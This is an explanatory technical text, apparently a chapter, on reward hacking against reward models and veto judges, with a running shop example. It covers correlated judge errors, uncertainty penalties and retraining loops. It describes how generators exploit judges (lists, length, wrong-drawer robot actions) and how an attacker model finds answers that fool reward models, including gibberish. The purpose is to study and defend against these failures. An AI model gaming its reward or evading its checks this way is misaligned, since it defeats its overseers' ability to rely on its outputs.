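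In a summarization task, summaries chosen by a single large reward model beat ordinary ones 85.3 percent of the time, on average. An ensemble whose members shared their pretraining raised this to 87.3 percent, and an ensemble of separately pretrained members raised it to 90 percent. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged the summaries, so it may share some of the tested models' errors, but a separate language-model judge also favored ensembles over single reward models.

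Eisenstein and colleagues trained generators against ensembles of reward models and looked for habits that all members rewarded. In the preference data for a chat assistant, about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After training against the ensemble, about 50 percent of the assistant's answers did. Summaries doubled in length when the reward models measured general quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when the reward models measured factual accuracy. Because all members rewarded these changes, the ensemble showed little uncertainty. The researchers explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same way.

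The two studies probably differ because they involve different kinds of error. Randomly flipped labels do not favor any style, but annotators' tastes can bias every member in the same direction.

Computation is a further obstacle, since five reward models need five times as much as one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one reward model with three output heads performed about as well as three separate models. However, heads on a shared model have even more in common than the fine-tuned copies that did worse in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues.

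### Errors that the members share

A simple calculation shows how much shared errors matter. If each member's error has variance 1 and any two errors have correlation ρ, then

error variance of the average of k members = ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five members reduces the error variance to 0.6, and adding more members cannot bring it below 0.5. In the normal model from earlier, the highest-scoring of 100 drafts has an average quality of 1.8 with one reward model. With five members, it is 2.3 if their errors are independent and 2.0 if the correlation is 0.5. Disagreement among the members reflects only the independent part of the error, which is half of its variance here, so it understates the uncertainty.

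*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for training a generator against an averaged ensemble. As members are added, the outcome approaches that of training on their expected score. If that expected score is too high for invented clauses, a bigger ensemble only makes training reproduce the error more reliably.

Recent measurements suggest that the overlap is large. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The number of independent votes that such a panel is worth is

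effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about one time in eleven. People also disagree about some of these sentences, so part of the measured error may be real ambiguity.

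Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula that matters most for a veto, the chance that two models both accept a false claim:

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 10 percent of false claims and the errors are independent, both accept 1 percent. With a correlation of 0.3, both accept 3.7 percent. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. For some pairs, up to 37 percent of the claims that both models accepted were false. The models judged a fixed set of claims. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors correlate more when one model judges what another has written, as a veto model usually does.

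A natural way to reduce correlated errors is to take the second model from another developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) partly supports this, finding that errors are more correlated among models with the same developer or architecture. But it also finds higher correlation among more accurate models, so correlation may increase as models improve. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same provider.

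Gorbett and colleagues help explain why switching families achieves so little even when it reduces the correlation. They used two kinds of simple classifier to read each model's verdicts from its internal activations. With one kind, pairing models across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim only fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With the other kind, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. The models' individual error rates mattered about as much as the correlation. A developer should therefore choose a second judge, regardless of who made it, by its accuracy on the system's own winning drafts and by how often it accepts the same bad drafts as the first judge.

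### Distance in the veto model's features

A single veto model can also supply an uncertainty estimate. Before it produces a score, a neural network turns the proposal into a long list of numbers, its internal features. The developer records these features for the training examples and measures how far a new proposal lies from them. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

distance² = (h − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − m)

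The vector h holds the proposal's features, m is their average over the training examples, and S is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together. The formula measures distance in units of normal variation. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 2 in training, another has 0.5, and the two are uncorrelated. A proposal that is 2 units from the average on only the first feature has a distance of 1, while one that is 2 units away on only the second has a distance of 4.

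The Mahalanobis distance between a proposal's features and those of the training data takes almost no extra compute to measure, because the network computes the features anyway. But a network may not learn features that its training task does not require. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance ranked a dog as more unusual than an image from the training classes only 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance, because the classifier's features did not separate dogs from cats. Similarly, a reward model whose training never required checking clauses against the returns policy may give real and invented clauses nearly identical features.

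Too many irrelevant features also cause errors. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images, detection improved by more than ten points on average. But they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and directions that worked for one kind of image did worse on others. A developer who already knows what the dangerous drafts look like can tune the detector this way, but adding such drafts to the veto model's training data would often be better.

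### Bayesian last layers and slower judges

A Bayesian last layer treats the weights that turn features into a score as uncertain. The more training examples had similar features, the more precisely they determine the weights that matter for a new proposal. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, applied the idea to a reward model that compares two answers directly. A comparison avoids the missing zero point, which makes the uncertainty of a single answer's score ill-defined. Their uncertainty is

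u = √(1 + λ × fᵀ V f)

where f is a transformed version of the pair's features, V is the remaining uncertainty about the weights after training, and λ is a scaling factor. The model divides its predicted score difference by u.

Suppose the model has a single feature, λ = 1, and V, the uncertainty about the feature's weight, starts at 1. Training includes 396 evenly matched pairs in which the feature equals 1. Each pair adds a quarter to the precision, which is the inverse of V, so V falls to 1/(1 + 99) = 0.01. For a similar pair, u is then 1.005, and the prediction hardly changes. If no training pair had the feature, V is still 1 and u is 1.41. A two-point lead then counts as 1.41 points, and the predicted probability that the leading answer is better drops from 88 to 80 percent.

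The advantage of u is that it separates doubt about close calls from doubt about unfamiliar drafts. Two familiar drafts can be so similar in quality that people would split evenly between them, and a slower judge adds little there. A second opinion might help with an unfamiliar pair, which has a high u even when the reward model strongly favors one draft. On two benchmarks, Xu and colleagues found that the reward model's accuracy fell as u rose. Sending the pairs with the highest u to a reasoning model improved accuracy more than sending the same number of random pairs.

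The gain from escalation depends on how often the slower judge is right when the veto model is wrong. Suppose 10 percent of winning drafts are bad and the detector flags half of those. If the slower judge catches 80 percent of the flagged bad drafts, the share of bad answers sent falls by four points, assuming the system has good replacements. If it repeats the veto model's mistake on 90 percent of them, the share falls by only half a point. Xu and colleagues could exploit a large difference in ability between judges. On a hard benchmark of subtle errors, a leading conventional reward model chose correctly 46.6 percent of the time, which is below chance, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 chose correctly 78.9 percent of the time.

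*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes the unfavorable case. Language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper, specialized judge, even at high effort, and passing cases from one to the other gained little. A developer can tell which case applies by labeling a sample of flagged drafts and testing the slower judge on only those drafts.

### Caution: a predictor trained on ordinary proposals

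The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* comes from reinforcement learning, where "curiosity" gives an agent a bonus for reaching situations that a small network predicts badly. High prediction error suggests that the situation is new and worth exploring. Caution reverses the sign and treats the error as a reason to distrust a score. It works as follows:

1. Freeze the reward model and take its internal features after the tenth layer as a fixed target.
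2. Let the generator write ordinary answers to a set of training questions. The answers need no labels.
3. Train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce the target's features for these answers.
4. For each new draft, measure the squared distance between the predictor's output and the target's features. This prediction error is the uncertainty.
5. Put scores and prediction errors on a common scale, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and select the draft with the highest penalized score.

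The general formula is

penalized score = score − λ × prediction error

The predictor was trained only on ordinary answers, so its error tends to be small on similar text and larger on unusual text. Running it takes about as much compute as running the reward model once more.

In the experiments, a weight λ of 0 uses only the reward model and a weight of 1 uses only the penalty, so the combined score is presumably (1 − λ) × score − λ × prediction error. The best weights were 0.6 to 0.8, which means the best mixes relied mostly on the penalty. At 0.8, one standard deviation of prediction error, the measure of unfamiliarity, cancels four standard deviations of score.

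The generator was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the main reward model was OASST, an older model from the OpenAssistant project. The predictor was trained only on answers to GSM8K questions, so the harder math problems in MATH-500 and the mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks in BigBench-Hard were unfamiliar to it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first at the best number of drafts and then at 512 drafts.

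| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline. It also raised the peak by about three points, which tuning the number of drafts could not have done.

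The method's accuracy depends on which features the predictor is trained to match and on how powerful the predictor is. When a random network replaced the reward model's features as the target, accuracy at 512 drafts never exceeded 74.9 percent, compared with 81.0 percent for caution. Apparently, the target must be features that the reward model itself uses. A more powerful predictor roughly halved the prediction error on ordinary answers but ended at 78.4 to 80.2 percent accuracy, while simpler predictors ended at 81.3 to 82.2 percent. The paper's explanation is that a very good predictor also reproduces the features of unusual answers, so its error no longer distinguishes them from ordinary ones. A developer therefore cannot choose the predictor by its training loss and needs labeled drafts to compare candidates.

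The predictor learns what is ordinary for the generator without using the reward model's training data. Caution can therefore detect how far selection moves the drafts, but it misses any earlier mismatch between the drafts and the reward model's training data. If the shop's ordinary drafts about medicines already differed from that data, a predictor trained on those drafts would still classify them as familiar.

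### When the penalty alone does best

On both of the harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model gave the best results. The sweep on BigBench-Hard began with a single draft, which left the reward model nothing to choose between, so a random answer is unlikely to be right more often than the reward model's peak of 17.3 percent. At 512 drafts, the penalty alone beat that peak by about five points. The reward model's top choice was right only 1.7 percent of the time, and adding its scores to the penalty halved the penalty's accuracy. The paper's explanation is that superficial features dominate the reward model's scores on problems much harder than its training examples.

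A measure of uncertainty should not pick out right answers on its own, so the penalty must also have contained information about quality. The paper's examples suggest that some of this information concerned format. The prompt required the generator to end with the answer after a row of number signs. On one question about laundry, a long, wrong answer without this ending ranked first of 1,000 under the reward model, and the penalty moved it to 996th. On another, the penalty moved a short, correct answer with the right ending from 976th to first. According to the paper, many answers to easier problems contain the right number in the wrong format, and the penalty filters these out.

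A developer who sees such a result should compare the penalty with a plain format check and with choosing the most common final answer. If either does equally well, it is the better choice because it takes less compute and is easier to understand. If the penalty does better than both, the system should use it without the reward model for that kind of question until the reward model has been retrained. Using the penalty alone permanently is risky because it favors whatever the generator usually writes. If most drafts misstate the returns policy in the same way, the penalty will favor drafts that repeat the error.

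The size of these effects may not carry over to current systems. The generator had only 3 billion parameters, and newer reward models may make fewer of the errors that the penalty corrected. The researchers chose OASST because it outperformed two newer small reward models on GSM8K. But if a reward model ranks the top drafts correctly, the penalty, like chi-squared pessimism, can only do harm. The paper's theoretical guarantee does not settle whether the effects carry over, since it assumes that the reward model is exactly right in some directions of feature space and wrong only in the others.

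### Three objections to detection

Critics of these methods point out that an unfamiliar draft is not necessarily wrong. Li and colleagues argue that feature distance and model uncertainty do not measure whether an input comes from a new distribution, and even knowing that would not show whether a draft is good. An unusual draft may be the only one that solves the customer's problem.

A penalty needs only a weaker assumption, that the score predicts quality less well when a draft is unfamiliar. In the normal model, if the error has twice the standard deviation on unfamiliar drafts, an unfamiliar draft needs a score of 8.75 to be as promising as a familiar one that scores 3.5. The developer can check the assumption by comparing familiar and unfamiliar drafts that have the same score, as described earlier. If they are equally good, the right penalty is zero. When good unusual drafts are valuable,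 escalating unfamiliar drafts is better than rejecting them.

The veto model can also confidently approve bad drafts that are familiar, and a detector of unfamiliarity will not flag them. For example, drafts that promise a refund whatever the policy says may be common in the training data because annotators liked them. If only 30 percent of the bad winning drafts are unfamiliar, even a perfect detector removes at most 30 percent of them. The developer can estimate this percentage by labeling a few hundred winning drafts and counting how many of the bad ones the detector flags.

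Contradictory answers can also reveal some confident errors. Gorbett and colleagues ask models about pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. A model that accepts both is wrong about one, and this error can be detected without knowing which claim is false. The shop could write similar pairs about its returns policy, for example that customers can return opened headphones after five weeks and that they cannot. Where up to 37 percent of jointly accepted claims were false, this check could certify without labels that at least 11 percent were false. It misses a model that consistently accepts the wrong policy, so the shop still needs people to check a random sample of confident answers.

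Selection also acts on the detector's errors. Choosing the highest penalized score among many drafts favors drafts that the reward model overrates and the detector misses. Suppose one draft in 1,000 wrongly gets a top score. A detector that catches 90 percent of these leaves one in 10,000 undetected. With 1,000 drafts, the detector cuts the chance of sending an overrated draft from 63 percent to about 10 percent, but with 10,000 drafts the chance returns to 63 percent. The detector therefore only allows ten times as many drafts at the same risk.

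A tenfold increase is enough for the many systems that never draw more than a few hundred proposals. A developer can also combine the penalty with a rule from the previous section that caps the density ratio, so that drawing more drafts no longer increases the risk from those the detector misses. Training a generator against the penalized score is more dangerous, because the generator can learn to write drafts that are overrated and look familiar, much as the generators in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments learned habits that no ensemble member penalized.

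The calculation also assumes that the detector's miss rate stays at 10 percent, which it may not. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims among those that two models had both accepted. It ranked a false claim above a true one 82 percent of the time on the kinds of data it had trained on, but only 64 to 66 percent of the time on new datasets (chance is 50 percent). A developer should therefore measure the miss rate on winning drafts at the largest n in use, and again whenever the questions change.

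## Training the veto model on the proposals it will judge

Selection rules and detectors limit the harm from a veto model's errors but don't remove the errors. To do that, the shop has to train its reward model on drafts that contain invented clauses and are labeled as bad. The drafts that get selected matter most, because the original training data often contains few like them.

### The retraining loop

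One round of retraining has six steps:

1. Collect recent questions, set some aside for testing, and draw proposals for the rest from the current generator.
2. Choose which proposals to label, taking most from the top of the score range and some at random.
3. Label them by a means that does not involve the veto model, such as staff who check each draft against the returns policy.
4. Add the new labels to the old training data and retrain the veto model.
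5. Draw fresh proposals for the questions set aside, select among them with the new scores, and label the winners.
6. If too many winners are still bad, start another round.

The reward model learns most from bad drafts that it scores highly. In Bradley–Terry training, the size of the correction from a pair equals the probability that the model gave to the wrong order. If a draft with an invented clause outscores a sound draft by two points, that probability is 0.88. If the sound draft leads by two points, it is 0.12, so the correction from the first pair is about seven times as large. The labeled set also needs good drafts with high scores. If every labeled draft that quotes a clause is bad, the model may learn to penalize correct quotations too.

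Step 5 requires new labels because retraining changes which drafts win. Rescoring the old winners would only show that the model has learned to avoid those particular mistakes.

Labels are usually the main cost. With 1,000 questions and 100 drafts for each, the shop generates and scores 100,000 drafts. If staff label each question's winner and one random draft, labeling takes about 67 hours at two minutes per label, plus additional time for the test in step 5.

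One round of labeling can be enough if the generator stays the same. But if the developer also trains the generator against the veto model's new scores, the generator will write proposals that were rare or absent when staff labeled the last batch. The developer then has to alternate between training the generator for a limited time and collecting new proposals from it to label. Developers of deployed output classifiers face a similar cycle when attackers change their wording.

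### Why accuracy on another model's outputs misleads

Public preference data costs much less than new labels, but a reward model that does well on it may judge the developer's own generator badly. To test this, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained five reward models, varying the share of prompts whose answer pairs came from the generator, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. The other pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A stronger reward model labeled all the pairs and stood in for true quality.

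| Share of prompts with the generator's own pairs | Accuracy on the generator's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |

A developer who tested only on UltraFeedback would choose the reward model in the top row, which is the worst at judging the generator's answers. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on the public answers but low accuracy on the generator's own were poor at training the generator and tended to cause reward hacking. Accuracy was probably not the only reason, since the models trained on more pairs of the generator's answers also spread their scores more widely, which speeds up training.

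The table also shows why step 4 keeps the old data. When half the prompts used the generator's own pairs, the reward model gained almost three quarters of the possible improvement on the generator's answers and lost almost nothing on the public ones. It lost 13 points on the public answers when trained with no public pairs.

### Filtering a generator and training it

Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model that orders answers perfectly is always optimal for best-of-n, because only the order of the scores matters there. Training also depends on how far apart the scores are. The training algorithm compares several answers to the same prompt and shifts the generator toward those that score above average. If all the answers score nearly the same, the scores give the algorithm little basis for favoring any of them.

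To test this, the researchers took their stand-in for true quality and moved its scores for different answers closer together, without changing their order. The generator improved more slowly with this perfectly accurate model than with less accurate ones whose scores were further apart. A reward model that is good at filtering answers can therefore be poor for training a generator. The best reward model for training also differed from one generator to another.

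Training also removes the cap that best-of-n puts on the density ratio. If one draft in 10,000 cites an invented clause, best-of-16 sends such a draft at most 0.16 percent of the time. If training against the reward model raises the share to one in 100, best-of-16 can send one 15 percent of the time. The shop can reduce a bad filter's effect at once by lowering n, but it has to retrain the generator to remove a learned habit.

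### A robot that learns to open the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, studied a generator that proposes movements for a robot arm instructed to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. A reward model called Robometer estimates the probability of success from eight camera frames of each attempt. The researchers trained the generator against this score and read the true outcome, which Robometer does not receive, from the simulator. They counted a wrong-object failure when the robot failed the task and opened the upper drawer instead.

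Before training, 17.2 percent of attempts succeeded and 14.1 percent were wrong-object failures. Over five training runs against the reward model Robometer, success rose by 10.2 points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. When the researchers instead rewarded attempts that actually opened the middle drawer, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. Training against a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, produced the same pattern as Robometer. On a physical robot, wrong-object failures made up 8.3 percent of 120 trials before training, 24.2 percent after training against Robometer, and 10.0 percent after training on the true outcome.

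Two common checks, the success rate during training and overall ranking accuracy, miss this failure. Success rose during training, and Robometer ranked a success above a failure 85 percent of the time, but it ranked a success above a wrong-object failure only 54 percent of the time. The overall figure is high because most failures were attempts that made little progress, and Robometer scored those low.

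The average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts. In theory, training with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each attempt by exp(λ × score), as softmax selection does. With a small λ, any outcome whose average score exceeds the overall average becomes more common. If every attempt got the average score of its kind (0.18 for the remaining failures), training with λ = 2 would raise successes from 17 to 30 percent of attempts and wrong-object failures from 14 to 23 percent, while the low-scoring failures would become less common.

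A developer can check for this before training by labeling one batch of attempts from the current generator and seeing whether any kind of failure scores above the average of the attempts it could replace. Luo and colleagues needed 120 to 512 attempts for this, while a single training run used 5,040. Their predictions from the check were right in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made the prediction before training. In a task where the robot stacks a cube on a block, they flagged one of three arrangements. Wrong-object failures rose from 20 to 69 percent in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

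### A verifier trained on optimized generators

As a control, Luo and colleagues trained a small verifier to recognize success in the drawer task, using 384 attempts labeled by the simulator. Of these, 96 came from a fixed set of 12 scenes and 288 from earlier stages of the project. The 288 included attempts by generators already optimized against Robometer, against the true outcome, or against Robometer combined with an earlier verifier. The researchers then froze the verifier and trained new generators against it. These runs started from a different generator, which succeeded in 23.0 percent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 16.6 percent. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

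| Score used for training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Verifier | +15.8 | −1.2 |
| Robometer × verifier | +15.5 | −0.6 |
| True outcome | +13.3 | −1.6 |

The verifier did as well as the true outcome, and adding Robometer to it did not help. Across all attempts from the runs with Robometer and with the product, the verifier ranked a success above a wrong-object failure 86 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for Robometer.

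A few hundred labels from the right task were therefore enough to fix this failure. The result does not show how much the attempts by optimized generators contributed, because the verifier also differed from Robometer in its labels, its inputs and its focus on one task. A developer could find out by comparing a verifier trained on ordinary attempts with one trained on the same number of attempts from optimized generators.

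The verifier also remained reliable under much stronger selection. In a restricted version of the experiment, the researchers froze the generator and trained only a selector that chose which of 24 fixed noise inputs to give it. This is close to filtering, since the generator cannot learn anything new. In the two runs that used the training algorithm GRPO, the selector trained on Robometer's score produced wrong-object failures in 107 of 128 attempts, up from 22. With the verifier's score, it produced none, and 108 attempts succeeded. So filtering can do more damage than training when it selects harder on the same scores.

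### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model without any new labels. They use importance weighting, which makes each old comparison count according to how likely the current generator is to write its two answers. For a prompt x with preferred answer a and rejected answer b,

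weight = [P_new(a | x) × P_new(b | x)] / [P_old(a | x) × P_old(b | x)]

The reward model minimizes a weighted average of its usual training loss. Each comparison's weight is the product of P_new/P_old for its two answers, where P_old is the probability of an answer under the generator that wrote the training answers and P_new is its probability under the current one. If the current generator is twice as likely to write the preferred answer and three times as likely to write the rejected one, the comparison gets a weight of six.

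Weighting helps when a reward model is too simple to fit all drafts equally well. With weighting, training finds the compromise that best fits the current drafts instead of the old ones. Adding more comparisons to ordinary training doesn't achieve this. But weighting can't supply missing information, so if none of the old drafts cites an invented clause, the model still learns nothing about drafts that do.

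Very unequal weights also waste data. If 1 percent of comparisons have a weight of 50 and the rest have weights near 0.5, then 10,000 comparisons give only about as much information as 400 equally weighted ones. The error bound in the paper grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. To avoid this, the researchers flatten the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. They retrain the reward model after every 100,000 training samples, and each time they reset the KL penalty to measure distance from the current generator instead of the original one.

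In the main tests, a larger reward model supplied the labels and judged how often the generator's answers beat reference answers. The table gives win rates for four of the six generator-task pairs.

| Generator and task | Ordinary training | One corrected reward model | Two in succession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
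| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

Much of the gain comes from resetting the KL penalty rather than from the weights. In a separate comparison with one run per method, the win rate was 59.6 percent with ordinary training and 71.7 percent with two corrected reward models. Resetting the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model raised it to 67.5 percent, about two thirds of the gain. Since the flattened weights are almost equal, some of the rest may come from switching to a newly trained reward model, whose random errors differ from those the generator has learned to exploit.

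The method also requires the probability that the old generator assigned to each training answer. A developer who collected the comparisons from a known model can calculate these probabilities, but public datasets that mix answers from many models rarely include them.

### Adapting with unlabeled proposals

A developer who has plenty of new proposals but no labels for them can use the method in Wu and Choudhury (2025), *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*. Their network has two outputs. One is the usual score, which learns from the old comparisons. The other is a critic that learns to tell old examples from new ones by their internal features, while the rest of the network learns to make the two look alike. The score then has to rely on features that old and new examples share. The paper gives the bound

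error on new examples ≤ error on old examples + (K/2) × distance

K limits how fast the score can change as a proposal changes. The distance is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change that would turn one set of examples into the other.

The researchers tested a model with 2 billion parameters in four settings. The table compares it with models trained only on old labels and with models trained on labels for the new examples.

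| Change | Old labels only | With unlabeled new examples | With new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese (accuracy) | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Clean to noisy text (accuracy) | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Ten labeled examples to the full dataset (accuracy) | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Short arguments to long essays (rank correlation) | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

The method worked as well as new labels when only the language changed, so it might suit the shop when customers start writing in Portuguese. For long essays, it made up little of the difference, and two simpler methods did equally well.

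Three of the settings involve a new kind of text. In the one with ten labeled examples, the labeled and unlabeled examples come from the same distribution. None involves a generator that changes under optimization, where the method could backfire. If the new drafts cite invented clauses and the old ones don't, making their features alike may erase the difference the reward model needs to learn. The bound does not rule this out, because it concerns the distance between the proposals themselves, while training only shrinks the distance between their features. A detector that measures distance in those features would also become less useful.

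### Searching for bad proposals on purpose

Ordinary selection may take many rounds to turn up rare failures. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, speed up the search by training a separate generator, the attacker, to produce them:

1. The attacker writes an answer, which the target reward model and a second reward model both score.
2. If the target's score is above its average for ordinary answers, the attacker's reward is the target's score minus λ times the second model's score, with λ typically above 1. Otherwise the attacker gets a lower reward.
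3. The developer keeps the answers that the target scores above that average and for which the difference in step 2 is unusually large, more than 1.96 standard deviations above its mean for ordinary answers.
4. Each of these becomes the rejected answer in a new pair. The preferred answer is an ordinary one to the same prompt with an above-average score.
5. The developer adds about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, retrains the reward model from scratch and attacks it again.

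One test used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to measure true quality. For all 128 test prompts, the attacker found an answer that the target reward model scored above average but whose true quality was in the bottom few percent. Training a generator against the target for three times the best number of steps produced such answers for only 1.3 percent of prompts. The attack also succeeded more than 80 percent of the time against three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters. These models gave high scores to answers without punctuation and to answers with random text in the middle.

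After two rounds of retraining, the attack no longer worked. Generators could then train against the new reward model for three times as many steps without reward hacking.

Nobody labels the attacker's answers by hand, so the method depends on the second reward model to recognize bad ones. Among the attacker's answers, the step 2 difference had a correlation of −0.70 with true quality, which is strong enough to identify the bad ones. Among ordinary answers the correlation was only −0.05, which is too weak to label those. If both reward models overrate invented clauses, the attacker also gets little reward for writing them. To catch these clauses, the shop would need a second model with access to the returns policy, or staff to check the answers.

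### A frozen judge that stayed calibrated

Retraining is not always necessary. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on math problems against a 26-billion-parameter judge. The judge estimates the probability that an answer is correct by reading each question with the options "correct" and "incorrect" in both orders and averaging the two results. The researchers adjusted its probabilities with two parameters, fitted to 1,024 labeled answers from other models, and then froze it.

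The researchers compared the frozen judge's probabilities with the answer key for all 25,600 answers the generator wrote over 100 training steps. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the stated probability and the share of correct answers, was 0.074. It was 0.141 for a judge that used the same underlying language model's ordinary token probabilities. The frozen judge slightly underestimated the generator throughout, and the gap did not grow. On a separate test, the generator's accuracy rose from 72.2 to 76.8 percent. It reached 76.9 percent when the researchers trained it on the answer key instead, and 72.8 percent when they used random rewards.

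The judge did worse when the problems changed. In a second experiment, the generator trained only on problems it usually failed. The judge gave the generator's answers an average 28 percent probability of being correct, but only 17 percent were. The generator still improved, but less than it did when trained with the answer key. Here, the harder problems hurt calibration more than the changes in the generator did.

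The math judge likely held up where Robometer did not because it could already recognize the errors that mattered. It ranked correct answers above incorrect ones 96 percent of the time on the generator's own output, while Robometer could barely tell the right drawer from the wrong one before training began. Size alone does not explain the difference. Robometer has about 4 billion parameters and the robot's generator fewer than 0.3 billion, so both veto models were roughly 15 times as large as the generators they scored.

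The evidence for a frozen judge comes from tests by its developers, who did one short run per reward on math problems. A longer run could still lead the generator to answers that the judge overrates.

### Whether a cautious generator is easier to exploit

Another way to reduce the need for retraining is to start from a generator that stays close to familiar text, but Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that this makes reward hacking worse. They first trained a language model with 14 billion parameters on preference pairs, using three values of β, a setting that controls how strongly training holds the generator to its starting point. They then trained the three resulting versions against an ensemble of reward models on math problems. The damage, measured as how far the score outgrew accuracy, added up over training, was 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 for β values of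 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38.

These results are weak evidence. Three unrelated numbers would be in ascending order one time in six. The setting β also controlled the KL penalty in the second stage, so the experiment does not isolate the first stage's effect. Sahoo and colleagues argue that conservative training makes the generator's output less varied, but the three versions were almost equally varied before the second stage, and the proof in the paper's appendix implies the opposite effect.

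The measure of damage is also fragile, because it divides accuracy by its value at the start of training. The difference between score and accuracy fell to about minus three million for the least conservative version, which suggests that its starting accuracy was zero. If so, almost any later correct answer would mask a rise in the score and make that version seem little damaged. Developers have no good reason yet to avoid conservative training, but they should test a conservative generator as thoroughly as any other.

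### Whether retraining removes errors or moves them

Each round of retraining turns up fewer bad winners if the process converges, but about as many as before if it only replaces old kinds of error with new ones. The outcome depends on how many kinds of error there are, how many examples the veto model needs to learn each one, and whether the generator changes.

Suppose that 1 percent of the drafts the shop's generator writes are overrated. These drafts are spread evenly over 1,000 kinds, such as different invented clauses, and they outscore every sound draft. With 100 drafts per question, 63 percent of the winners are overrated. In each round, staff label the winners for 1,000 new questions, and the reward model learns to recognize a kind from one labeled example. The share of overrated winners then falls to 41 percent after one round, 22 percent after two and 10 percent after three. But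 if the model needs ten examples of each kind, the first round barely helps, because most kinds appear only once or not at all.

The generator stays the same in this calculation. If the developer trains the generator against the new scores, a kind of error that labeling didn't catch can go from one draft in 100,000 to being common, and the share of bad winners can rise again.

Some experiments suggest that repeated retraining converges. Bukharin and colleagues' attack stopped working after two rounds, and generators then trained for longer without trouble. In Ackermann and colleagues' tests, a second corrected reward model improved on the first in five of six pairings of generator and task. The verifier in *CRITICHACK* withstood optimization after training on a few hundred labels, some of them for outputs from generators that had already exploited earlier scores.

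Other results suggest that retraining can move errors or leave them hidden. When an attack stops working, this shows only that this kind of search no longer finds errors. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) notes that the attacker in the earlier work can write only readable text, and uses a search that also covers token strings that are not language. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, the reward model trained only on the generator's own answers became much worse at judging other answers, so it would misjudge a generator that went back to writing them. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their correction does not guarantee convergence to the best generator. Even if the loop converges, the winning scores will still be too high, because retraining does not remove the winner's curse.

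The evidence favors convergence when the generator is fixed and the errors fall into a limited number of kinds. It is unclear whether the process also converges when the generator keeps training against each new veto model, because none of these experiments ran for more than a few rounds.

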